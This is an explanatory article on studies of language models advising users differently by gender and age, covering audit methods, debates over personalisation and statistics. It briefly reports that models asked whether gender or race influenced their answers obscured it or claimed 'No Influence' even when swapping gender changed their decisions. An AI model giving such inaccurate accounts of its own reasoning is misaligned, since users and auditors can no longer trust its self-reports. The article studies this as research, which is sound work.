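# How Language Models Advise People Differently by Gender and Age

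## What it means for a chatbot to advise people differently

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what to do about money, work, health or a partner. Researchers have found that the large language models behind these chatbots sometimes give different advice depending on the gender or age of the person asking, even when the rest of the request is the same.

In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave 33 models from five companies pairs of messages from investors asking how to divide their savings. The messages in each pair were identical except that one contained "man" where the other contained "woman". On average, the models advised women to hold 1.8 percentage points less in equity funds, which invest in company shares, than men. For someone with $50,000, the difference is $900.

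Since only the one word changed, that word caused the gap. The gap doesn't show which investor got better advice, because holding less in shares lowers both risk and expected return. The comparison also doesn't show why the models respond this way or whether real investors would follow their advice. The gap may be smaller for users who say more about themselves. When Foltyn and Olsson gave the models more detail about the investor, it shrank but did not disappear.

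All of this depends on averages over many answers, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. A user who sent just one message of each kind would learn almost nothing from a difference between the answers.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model builds its answer one piece of text at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece based on everything written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

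Those probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Then, in preference tuning, they adjust it again to give answers that human or automated raters prefer. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, gives an example of the difference, in which a user asks GPT-4o-mini what "44:4" is. Before the later training, a user named Melissa got the answer that it was a ratio of adults to infants, while a user named Anthony got an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. With the finished model, both got the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

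The infants in Melissa's answer may not reflect a stereotype. Eloundou and colleagues warn against concluding anything from one or two responses, because the software usually picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often. One different word early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the likeliest word, but not every model lets users choose zero.

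In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked US adults to write their own requests for financial advice and sent each request to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 five times. The recommended share of savings in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, meaning that answers to the same message typically differed from their average by about that much. Most of this variation came from the model writing new advice each time, and only a small part came from a second model converting the advice into numbers. A gap of 1.8 points therefore can't be detected by comparing a single pair of answers. A rough calculation suggests that a tester would need about a hundred answers to each version of a request to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

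Random variation can also look like prejudice. Eloundou and colleagues discuss a request for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time, regardless of who asks. If a woman and a man each make the request, there is a one-in-four chance that she gets education projects and he gets engineering ones, and the same chance of the reverse. A single pair of responses that fits the stereotype is therefore not evidence of bias.

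Whether a chatbot answers people differently can also depend on small changes in the wording of a request. With the original request, the mix of answers varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix became the same for both names. Differences in wording are one reason why studies of the same question can disagree.

The standard way to test whether a chatbot advises people differently is a counterfactual audit. A tester sends the same request many times, changing only a personal attribute such as gender, and then compares the answers given to each group.

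### How gender or age reaches the model

A model can respond to a user's gender or age only if its input contains an identity cue, which is anything that indicates either one. An explicit cue is a direct statement, such as "I am a woman" or "I am 62". An implicit cue is an indirect signal, such as a first name, a pronoun, an occupation or a style of writing.

Most people do not state their gender when they ask for help. In the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, 83% of the requests for financial advice contained no explicit sign of it, even counting words such as "mother" and "wife". A chatbot can still pick up gender indirectly, often from a name. Users who paste in a CV for editing also give their name, and some chatbots ask for one at the start.

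Occupation can also signal gender. *Implicit bias in LLMs* tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, with 2,400 requests for financial advice that signalled gender only through typically female or typically male professions. Requests that implied a woman got less risky suggestions in simpler and more patronising language.

A model can infer a user's gender from the hobbies and snacks they mention. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated conversations in which users introduced themselves and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mentioned neutral items, such as bread, and others mentioned items that people associate with a particular group, such as beer for men. To see what the model had inferred, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a user's likely group from the numbers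 inside the model as it processes the text. In one conversation, a man told Google's Gemma 2 that he was male and then talked about clothing design, and the model came to treat him as a woman. With Meta's Llama 3.1, the probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases where the user's stated gender conflicted with the stereotyped topics.

Asking a chatbot what it has assumed about a user is a poor way to find out. When users discussed topics stereotypically associated with a group without stating their own, then asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named that group in at most 2% of answers. Yet the probes showed that the topics had shifted the models' internal representation of the user.

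That internal picture does not always change the advice. When the user's stated gender conflicted with the stereotypes, only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often in its replies to ordinary requests. The conversations were extreme, with a stereotyped item in every question, and the three models were small and are now well behind the leading chatbots. The experiment establishes that stereotypes can affect replies through the internal picture, but it is harder to say how often this matters in a normal conversation.

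Memory is another way for personal details to reach a chatbot, and the user may have forgotten about it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings in ChatGPT, one that stores details a user has asked it to keep, such as a name, and one that lets it draw on past chats. ChatGPT can therefore use months of personal details to answer a question that contains none. Users can switch both settings off or open a Temporary Chat, which neither uses nor updates memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. They also found almost the same pattern of gender bias across their tests whether the name was stored in memory or supplied in a written profile (a correlation of 0.97), so how ChatGPT gets the name may matter less than the name itself.

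Chatbots can also treat people differently by age through a deliberate mechanism. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals it uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use, and any age the user has given. If the estimate points to a minor, the account may move to a version with extra protections, even if the user previously had the adult version (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). Adults can verify their age to remove the protections. OpenAI discloses that a separate system sorts accounts this way, but nobody tells users when a mention of clothing design has changed what the model infers about them.

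### Advice to a person and decisions about a person

Most older research on unfair algorithms concerns decisions about people who aren't using the system themselves, such as when a bank's software scores a loan application or an employer's software screens CVs. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness in these cases "third-person fairness". They call fairness toward the user "first-person fairness", which applies when, for example, a chatbot helps someone write a CV.

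The difference between giving advice and making decisions affects who can notice a problem. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, a study of advice on job negotiations, point out that an employer usually has the records needed to compare what it offered men and women. A job candidate who asks a chatbot what salary to request has no such records. She sees only her own answer, which may be sensible, and not what an otherwise identical man would have been told. Any harm also reaches her differently, because a screening system can reject her outright, while advice affects her only if she acts on it.

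Findings about the decisions models make do not necessarily apply to the advice they give. Eloundou and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tamkin and colleagues, who found that a model making yes-or-no decisions about people favoured women by roughly 34%. Born and colleagues found that models advised women to request lower salaries than they advised men to request. A model that favours women when judging applicants could still give them more timid advice, so evidence on screening is useful here mainly for understanding how models handle gender.

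Many people also want advice from chatbots. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, took a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and kept those from unique users, about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, or about 38,000 conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The count left out requests for general facts, so it would probably not include someone who asked about a drug's side effects without asking whether to take it. Some users told Claude that they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

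Surveys, which count people instead of conversations, give much larger numbers. In the sample that Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed, 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. They also cite 2025 surveys by Lloyds Banking Group and J.D. Power in which around half of adults in Britain and the United States reported using these tools for financial guidance. The two kinds of figure are compatible because someone who asks about a pension once and about spreadsheets fifty times counts fully in a survey but adds little to the share of conversations about finance. Neither source perfectly represents the public, since Anthropic's data covers only Claude users and Choukhmane and colleagues recruited their respondents through an online research platform.

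### Supply, demand and relevant differences

When women and men get different advice from a chatbot, the cause may be the model, what they asked, or both. Choukhmane and colleagues use two terms from economics to distinguish these causes.

A supply-side difference arises when the model answers the same request differently because the writer's stated identity changes. The researchers took requests that did not explicitly indicate the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In a single round of advice, the model recommended a share in diversified stock funds that was 0.54 percentage points lower for "I am a woman" than for "I am a man".

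Demand-side differences arise because groups of users write different requests. In the survey, men were more likely to bring up stocks and investment strategies, and women debt and safe places for cash. When the added label was the same, women's requests drew a recommendation 0.96 points lower than men's. In this experiment, about two-thirds of the combined gap came from what people wrote and one-third from how the model treated the label. An audit that changes one word, like Foltyn and Olsson's, measures only the supply side.

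A good adviser ought to advise people differently when the difference is relevant, meaning that a fact tied to sex or age justifies it, such as a different disease risk or time to retirement. For example, an older worker has fewer years of wages left to make up a loss, so a chatbot that gave a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old the same portfolio would be advising at least one of them badly. GPT-5.2 recommended a falling share of stocks after about age 45, which matches textbook theory.

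The hard cases involve facts about group averages. Women may on average prefer flexible hours more than men do, and an adviser could treat that as a reason to prioritize flexibility for a woman who has not mentioned it. Born and colleagues call this statistical discrimination, which means treating an individual according to the average of their group, whether or not that average is accurate. An adviser can work out a retirement date fairly directly from a person's age, but cannot infer that someone wants flexible hours because she is a woman.

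### "Sex", "gender" and who is missing

Papers in this field use "sex" and "gender" loosely. "Sex" normally refers to biology and "gender" to identity or social role, yet many papers write "female" and "male" for both. Eloundou and colleagues state that they mean gender identity. Most audits vary a name, a pronoun or a word such as "woman" and measure the model's response to that signal. The ambiguity matters little for a question about salary, but it can matter for one about the heart or the prostate, because the right answer may depend on anatomy or hormones, which the word "woman" or "man" does not always indicate.

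Most of the studies compare only women and men. Neplenbroek and colleagues included non-binary users but could not find documented stereotypes about them for food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, so they could test only whether stereotypes about women or men overrode a user's stated non-binary identity. Age gets less attention than gender. Choukhmane and colleagues randomised labels for gender and race but not for age. The job candidates in Born and colleagues' first experiment were either 35 or 45, so we can learn little from it about how a chatbot would advise someone of 19 or 70.

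## Three views of why advice differs and whether it is unfair

People who accept the same audit results still disagree about what they mean. Some argue that models discriminate by basing advice on stereotypes. Others argue that a good adviser has to consider sex and age, so some differences are sound personalisation. Sceptics doubt many of the gaps because the differences are small, change with the design of the test or would rarely come up in a real conversation. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from researchers who believe that models discriminate.

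### Discrimination in sensible-looking advice

Born and colleagues, who tested advice on job negotiations, argue that basing advice on a user's assumed group rather than on what the user has said is "a form of discrimination". The job candidates in their tests mentioned no children, caring duties or preferences, but the models still prioritized parental leave and remote work more for women, and company shares and relocation help more for men.

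All of these are reasonable things to negotiate for. Born and colleagues object to models moving parental leave up the list for women and down the list for men when neither has mentioned it, not to women asking for it. The order matters because the issues a candidate plans to raise limit the deals she can reach. A woman whose chatbot never brings up company shares may not ask for any.

Users are unlikely to notice this. Born and colleagues describe the models' answers as "individually plausible yet systematically different", and Jagielnicka (2026) makes the same charge more bluntly in the subtitle of *AI's Advice to Women?*, "How algorithms make sexism sound sensible". A woman can check a suggested salary against published pay, which more employers now disclose, but she has no similar benchmark for a list of priorities, because employers tend to settle matters such as flexible hours case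 by case. Without an audit, she cannot find out what the model would have told an otherwise identical man.

She could ask the chatbot whether her gender affected its answer, but the reply may not be reliable. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked popular models to recommend universities and neighbourhoods to Americans of four racial groups. Race influenced the answers even when the user had only hinted at it. Among students who described the same worry about cost, those who wrote in a dialect associated with Hispanic speakers heard more about lenient admissions. When the researchers asked whether race had played a part, the models' replies tended to obscure its influence. The study tested only race, so replies about gender may be more reliable. Repeating the request as a man would not help her much either, since a single pair of answers cannot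 show whether gender made the difference.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) take a stricter position in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. They believe that "people cannot be treated differently based on their sex, gender" or any other biological, social or psychological characteristic. They also worry about chatbots that remember past conversations. Few people would give their sex, ethnicity and migration history in one request for salary advice, but a chatbot with memory may already have all three.

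The best reply is that these principles forbid too much. Taken literally, the rule that Sorokovikova and colleagues propose would stop a chatbot from telling men and women about different cancer screenings. The definition from Born and colleagues is narrower, but it still seems to cover a doctor who considers a patient's sex before hearing her medical history, which most people would consider competent. Different advice also doesn't show that anyone is worse off. A woman who wants flexible hours may be glad that the chatbot put them first, and Born and colleagues accept that their models' suggestions would suit some users.

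### The case for personalisation

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues on principle for treating groups differently. It points out that "discriminate" can mean either telling groups apart or treating them unjustly, and that research on fair AI often confuses the two. It argues that in many cases "we actually desire group discrimination". One of its examples is the US military draft, which applies to men but not women, so a model that treats both sexes the same gets the law wrong.

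They reviewed 37 existing fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model ignores differences between groups. They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which a model can answer correctly only by telling groups apart. In late 2024, two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular fairness tests seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions. Telling models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was.

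None of this justifies giving women lower salary figures. Wang and colleagues mostly asked models about groups in general rather than asking for advice to a particular user, and they left out medical reasons for treating people differently. They also warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination. Their results show only that identical treatment is not enough to make a model fair.

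Treating everyone identically can favour one group. Kantharuban and colleagues found that when a request gave no hint of the user's race, the recommendations were close to those for White users. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that matched their group equally well. They add that people often want personalised recommendations, and that personalisation is hard to distinguish from bias in practice.

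Supporters of personalisation can also point out that pay, attitudes to risk, health and the number of years left to invest all vary, on average, with sex or age. Born and colleagues consider this defence of the advice they measured, namely that the models may simply be predicting what women and men tend to want.

They reply that this is still statistical discrimination, even if the averages are accurate. Even if most women wanted flexible hours, the advice would be wrong for a woman who wanted a promotion, and she couldn't tell that it was based on a guess about what she wanted.

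They also argue that circumstances shape preferences. A woman may value flexible hours because she expects to do most of the childcare, or because her workplace makes other arrangements difficult. Born and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Amen Jalal suggesting that women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms converge when the long-term cost in pay is made clear. A chatbot that recommends flexibility without mentioning this cost may therefore be catering to a preference that some users would revise if they knew about it. If it does this for millions of people, it could help preserve the pattern it learned from.

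Models may also guess facts that users could provide if asked. *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a test in which Kriti Mahajan asked GPT-4o for financial advice for invented people in India. She gave the model no information about their finances and had it estimate what they owned and earned. In the prompts that varied gender but not caste, it estimated that men had 60.1% more than comparable women. Men in India may well be richer on average, but a woman with substantial savings gains nothing from an adviser who assumes she is poor.

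Personalisation can also hide useful options. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models left out more items relevant to the question when they were given a user profile, stored memories or both. For requests for advice, the chance of losing a useful item varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. Such omissions are harder for a user to deal with than unsuitable suggestions, which she can see and ignore.

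### When a difference is relevant

A difference is relevant only if it involves a fact that changes what would be good advice for this person, and if sex or age is a reasonable guide to that fact.

The number of years to retirement meets both conditions, since it affects how much risk a saver can take and age is a good but imperfect guide to it. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to older savers, and the averages argument gives little reason to object. A user who plans to work until 75 can correct the assumption about retirement by saying so.

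A wish for flexible hours meets only the first condition, because gender doesn't reliably predict who wants them. The chatbot can ask users whether they want flexible hours, or give everyone the same list and let them choose.

Disease risk is a harder case. The adviser still relies on an average, and most people in a high-risk group will not have the disease, yet few would want a doctor to ignore the risk. One reason is that patients often cannot supply the missing fact. A woman knows whether she wants flexible hours, but she may not know whether her tiredness is a sign of a heart attack. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) note in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* that extreme tiredness and nausea are a heart attack symptom for many women but may not signal an emergency for most men. Another reason is that medical advice does not create the risk it responds to, whereas career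 advice may strengthen the preferences it assumes. The case against personalisation is therefore much weaker in medicine than in career advice.

That does not make every medical difference relevant. Weeber and colleagues tested models with questions about whether to seek medical attention. Doctors had confirmed that the right answers did not depend on the user's demographic group. When users stated their age, the models still told older people to seek help more often, in some comparisons by over 10 percentage points.

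Attitudes to investment risk fall somewhere between retirement dates and flexible hours. A saver's tolerance for losses should affect the advice, and women may on average be more cautious than men. But savers can describe their own attitudes, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for most of the gap in stock funds that Choukhmane and colleagues measured. Tailoring advice to a request for somewhere safe to keep cash is ordinary good practice. It is harder to justify changing the advice further when "I am a woman" is added to the same request.

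*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that respond to speech, makes a similar distinction. It warns that inferring preferences from age or gender "can itself constitute stereotyping". To test whether models could use a speaker's gender when asked to, the study used health questions whose answers depend on biological sex, and products that differ only in whether they are labelled for men or women.

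Models do not apply such a test reliably on their own. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models decide whether a situation called for treating groups differently before answering the question. This was the best of five methods at recognising justified differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The researchers suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but often fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. However, telling a model the correct decision on whether to treat groups differently did not always improve its final answer.

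### The sceptics' case

Press coverage of the study by Sorokovikova and colleagues shows why some readers are wary of such findings. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) gave an example in which OpenAI's o3 model told a woman to ask for $280,000 and an otherwise identical man to ask for $400,000. The five models listed in the paper do not include o3.

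Birchtree's blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* accepts the study and its general finding on salaries but criticises the example as far from typical. The blogger gave o3 the same prompt and got a higher figure for the woman, but cautioned that one attempt proves nothing either way.

The blogger also complained that the prompt required a dollar figure with no explanation, which is not how most people use a chatbot. When the blogger asked for reasons, o3 advised the woman to open 5–10% above the 75th percentile of local pay, citing the gender pay gap. The blogger called this "a very reasonable way to address the issue".

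That answer raises the woman's figure because of a fact about women in general, so the rule against treating people differently would forbid it. Wang and colleagues suggest a more permissive guide, the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should most benefit the least advantaged, which might allow the higher figure. The example also shows a weakness in the argument from averages, because an average alone can't determine which advice is better. The fact that women earn less could lead a model to suggest a lower salary, because that is what employers tend to pay, or a higher one, to make up for the gap.

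Sceptics can also draw on the study's own results. Sorokovikova and colleagues told models to answer test questions as a man, a woman or a member of various ethnic and migrant groups. The scores differed by more than chance would readily explain in only five of 720 comparisons, and in only two after a correction for making so many comparisons. In salary advice, 27.8% of 400 comparisons showed a significant difference, well above what chance would produce. But only a tenth of those comparisons compared women with men, and the rest concerned ethnicity or migration.

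Some gaps favour women. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models to mark a user's answer to a test question, every significant difference involved the models accepting women's answers more often, even when the answers were wrong. This may not help users who are trying to learn. In *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, Popular AI (2026) describes a study of ten models that blamed men more than women for the same conduct in relationship conflicts. These results count against the idea that models always disadvantage women.

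A more serious problem for the discrimination view is that the direction of a gap can depend on how a user reveals their gender. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law, signalling gender through names, past conversations or direct labels. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced clear gaps in opposite directions. A test using one signal would have disagreed with the majority about the direction in 22.6% of cases. They warn against treating these as gaps between all men and women, because the prompts represented only Black and White users and race may have affected the results.

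Weeber and colleagues found that artificial prompts can also make differences look more common. They tested 24 combinations of task and personal attribute, covering gender, age and race. Significant differences appeared in 20 combinations when users stated their identity directly, in nine when the model was given earlier conversations written by real people, and in one when it was given only a name in its background instructions. The researchers consider the earlier conversations the most realistic signal, and conclude that very explicit cues "may overestimate personalization effects".

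Nine out of 24 is still substantial, though. An unstable gap can also affect individual users. If a model gives a woman worse advice when it knows her name and better advice when it knows her chat history, the average gap may be close to zero, but she has still received unequal advice both times. And not every finding depends on an explicit label. All four models that Born and colleagues tested with only names and pronouns recommended higher salaries to men.

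The reply about small gaps is less convincing. Born and colleagues argue that slight differences could matter when models repeat them across millions of conversations. That may be true for society, but it does not increase the effect on any one person. Their argument also assumes that users follow the advice.

### Questions that divide the three views

The disagreement is partly about the direction and size of the gaps. The claim that chatbots steer women toward traditional roles holds only if the gaps consistently run in the same direction. If the direction depends on whether the model sees a name or a past conversation, the models are treating people arbitrarily, which is a different problem and needs a different remedy. The size of the gaps is also unsettled, since the largest salary gap among the four models that Born and colleagues compared was ten times the smallest.

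People also disagree about whether the gaps appear in ordinary use. Sceptics point out that few users state their gender before asking a question, while Sorokovikova and colleagues expect models to have that information from memory. Weeber and colleagues' results from real conversations give each side some support. More tests with real conversations would do more to settle the question than another experiment that adds "I am a woman" to a prompt.

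Whether personalisation can excuse the gaps depends partly on where they come from. Birchtree attributes the lower salary figures to training data from a society with a gender pay gap. Sorokovikova and colleagues suspect that the gaps in marking test answers arose because later training made models too agreeable toward groups that often face stereotypes. Born and colleagues say their study design cannot identify the source. If a model exaggerates real differences between groups, or reflects differences that don't exist, the argument from averages fails even if it is acceptable to tailor advice to group averages.

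Finally, judging the harm requires knowing whether the advice changes what people do. Born and colleagues did not test this, but they cite decades of research in which people's expectations before a negotiation affected the outcome. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated savers who followed every recommendation, which shows what the advice could do but not how many people would take it. If most users ignored the advice, someone who judges it by its results would have little to object to, but Sorokovikova and colleagues would still consider it wrong because they object to the unequal treatment itself.

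## How audits detect unequal advice

Critics of discrimination, supporters of personalisation and sceptics all argue from counterfactual audits, and they often disagree because researchers build those audits differently.

Auditors can't detect unequal advice reliably by asking the chatbot whether gender affected its answer. Kantharuban and colleagues showed this for race, and *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) shows it for gender. In the gender study, models read about a conflict between two values, with a man or a woman in each role, then chose which decision to support and reported whether gender had influenced them. Some models frequently changed their decision when the researchers swapped the genders, yet still reported "No Influence".

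### Setting up the test

A tester first chooses a request that people might really make. Most researchers write their own requests, but some, such as Choukhmane and colleagues, add gender labels at random to real users' messages. Ideally, the right answer does not depend on gender or age, so any difference in the advice is hard to justify. Tonneau and colleagues' salary requests, for example, give the job, type of company, city, degree and work experience, so gender should not affect the answer. Because a single wording could produce a fluke, they expanded 501 requests into 14,440 by combining different symptoms, job profiles, legal problems and cities.

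The tester then adds the identity cue. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses the template "I am a [Age] [Gender] [Nationality] professional", followed by a request that stays the same in every version. If women get lower figures than men, a version with no cue lets the tester check whether the cue lowered the women's figures or raised the men's.

An audit should change only the person's gender or age and keep everything else the same, including the model version, its settings and the instructions. This is easy to get wrong. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested how five models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. It covers decisions about people rather than advice to them, and mainly race, but it examines the audit method unusually closely. In one part, rewording the instructions seemed to produce a penalty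 of 0.32 points for Black applicants on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that part happened to be on weaker applications. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the effect of the rewording to 0.01 points.

Next, the tester sends each version many times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers.

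Auditors then turn the answers into data. The easy way is to ask the model for only a number. They can also let the model write freely and categorize the text afterwards. In their first experiment, Born and colleagues collected 6,000 open-ended answers about job negotiations and extracted 139,151 mentions of things to negotiate, about 23 per answer. They used software to group similar phrases and checked the groups by hand.

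Percentages from coded text are easy to misread. Born and colleagues report that 80% of the mentions of childcare support came in advice to women. Because this is a share of mentions, readers cannot tell from it how many women received the suggestion. Eight mentions out of ten would give the same percentage as 800 out of 1,000.

Refusals also matter, because a model may refuse one group more often than another. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 how much to offer for a house. When the prompt gave no details about the property, GPT-4 failed to give a usable number in 31 of 2,000 answers for sellers with names associated with Black Americans, and in 12 of 2,000 for sellers with names associated with White Americans. Dropping those answers could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers replaced each one with the median answer for that group.

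### What each cue carries

Every cue that signals gender or age also signals something else. The table lists the main cues and what a tester could mistake for an effect of gender or age when using each one.

| Cue | Example | What else it can signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "I am a woman", "I am 62" | That the writer thinks the detail matters, or that this is a fairness test |
| First name | Emily, Jamal | Race, class, religion, nationality, generation |
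| Pronoun or family word | "she", "mother" | A pronoun suggests that someone else is asking; a family word reveals marriage or children |
| Occupation | Nurse, software developer | Income, education, working hours, pension |
| Writing style | Tentative or blunt phrasing | Confidence, education, mood |
| Earlier conversation | Past chats about cars or recipes | Interests, knowledge, politeness |

Audits have traditionally used names to signal identity. Economists sent employers matching CVs under different names long before anyone tested a chatbot this way. But "a name rarely points to one clean attribute" (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026). If a model treats Emily differently from Jamal, the cause could be gender, race or assumed wealth. Names can also suggest age. One list of White women's names that Tonneau and colleagues used includes both Phyllis and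 Katelyn, which suggest women about fifty years apart in age.

Testers deal with this by using many names and balancing them across groups. Born and colleagues used only stereotypically White names in their second experiment. This keeps race from confounding the comparison, but it also means the experiment can't show whether the same gaps would appear for other users.

A model may also miss the demographic cue in a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, it identified between 9% and 36% of the Black users from their names, depending on the list of names, and 99% when a label stated their race. Where the model's guess affected the answers, it had more effect than the race the researchers had meant to signal. First names usually signal gender more clearly than race, but a name audit may still find no gap only because the model missed the cue.

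Stated labels avoid that problem, but they may make the model more cautious. Salinas and colleagues avoided them partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when told a person's race. Stated labels can also make answers more skewed. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026), a model's answers associated the combined form of ADHD, which involves both inattention and hyperactivity, with women 93.1% of the time when the gender cues were explicit. With implicit cues the figure was 60.7%, close to the study's clinical benchmark of 61.3%. One possible explanation in the study is that explicit cues trigger an overcorrection learned from training against bias. An audit that used only one kind of cue would have reached a conclusion about the model's accuracy that depended on which kind it used.

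Writing style may affect a model's advice more than a name does. *It's How You Ask* (2026) combined phrasing typical of women or men with an instruction to sign off under a woman's or man's name, and the phrasing changed the outputs more than the name did. This result is hard to interpret because more cautious advice may be a sensible response to a tentative writer, even if more women than men write that way.

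Including an earlier conversation most closely resembles how chatbots with memory learn about people, but it also adds the most extra material. The requests that Tonneau and colleagues used averaged 42 words without a past conversation and between 182 and 288 with one. The longer versions were also more positive and more polite. Any of these changes could cause a difference in the answers.

Tonneau and colleagues found that, for race, the type of cue changed the answers more than the group it signalled. They measured how far each cue moved the answers from those given without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users were almost identical when the type of cue was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.66 for the same group under different types of cue. They report similar results for gender. Weeber and colleagues compared six cues across seven models and found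 higher agreement between cues, but still enough variation to change conclusions about bias. Both teams advise against relying on a single cue.

### Comparing the answers

The simplest result is the mean difference, which is the average answer for men minus the average answer for women. It is in units users understand, such as dollars, but it needs a measure of how much of the difference could be due to chance.

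Suppose a chatbot's salary suggestions have a standard deviation of $10,000 within each group, and the average for men is $2,000 higher. With n answers per group, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap, is:

standard error = standard deviation × √(2 ÷ n)

The t value is the gap divided by its standard error. As a rule of thumb, if there were no real difference, t would be above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time by chance. Cohen's d measures the effect size by dividing the gap by the standard deviation.

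| Answers per group | Standard error | t | Likely range for the true gap (95%) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $2,582 | 0.8 | −$3,200 to $7,200 | 0.2 |
| 400 | $707 | 2.8 | $600 to $3,400 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | $141 | 14.1 | $1,700 to $2,300 | 0.2 |

The gap is the same size in every row. With 30 answers the tester can't tell it from chance, and with 10,000 the tester can be almost certain it exists, but it is no more important. A d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen man's answer would be higher than a randomly chosen woman's about 56% of the time, assuming the answers follow a bell curve.

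In Born and colleagues' first experiment, the average gap in suggested salary was $2,408, with a standard error of $159 and a t-statistic of 15.1. The t-statistic is large because of the 6,000 answers as well as the size of the gap, so the dollar figure is a better measure of how much the gap matters to a job candidate.

Cohen's d can mislead too. In an audit, the standard deviation measures how much the model's answers vary, not how much real salaries vary. If a stricter prompt cut the standard deviation from $10,000 to $2,000, a $2,000 gap would have a d of 1 instead of 0.2, although the woman would lose the same amount.

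Comparing averages can also miss a difference in spread. A model might suggest the same average salary for women and men, but its figures for women might vary much more. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* describes a hiring test called JobFair that measures average level and spread separately for this reason.

#### Odds ratios

For outcomes that either happen or don't, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a chatbot mentions flexible hours in 60% of answers to women and 40% of answers to men:

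odds ratio = (0.60 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.60) = 2.25

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. In this example, women hear about flexible hours 1.5 times as often as men (60% against 40%), even though the odds ratio is 2.25. Born and colleagues use odds ratios for their ranking task. Remote work had an odds ratio of 2.32, meaning higher odds of a high rank for women, and company shares had an odds ratio of 0.61, meaning higher odds for men. Dividing 1 by 0.61 gives about 1.6, the odds ratio for men relative to women, so the gender difference was larger for remote work than for shares.

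#### Answers that are not independent

The formula for the standard error assumes that every answer is a separate piece of evidence. In a name audit it isn't, because a thousand answers to "Emily" may share some quirk of that name. A mixed-effects regression allows for this by estimating the quirks along with the gap:

answer = baseline + gap × (1 if the cue signals a woman, 0 if a man) + quirk of the name + quirk of the request + leftover variation

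Suppose the 10,000 answers per group in the salary example came from just 20 women's names and 20 men's names, and the average answer for each name varied within its group with a standard deviation of $1,000. The standard error would rise from $141 to about $346, and t would fall from 14 to about 6. Sending more requests with the same names could not bring the standard error below $316, so the tester would need more names to reduce it further.

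#### Many tests at once

A tester who makes enough comparisons will find a gap by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, about two would still pass the usual 5% threshold, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%.

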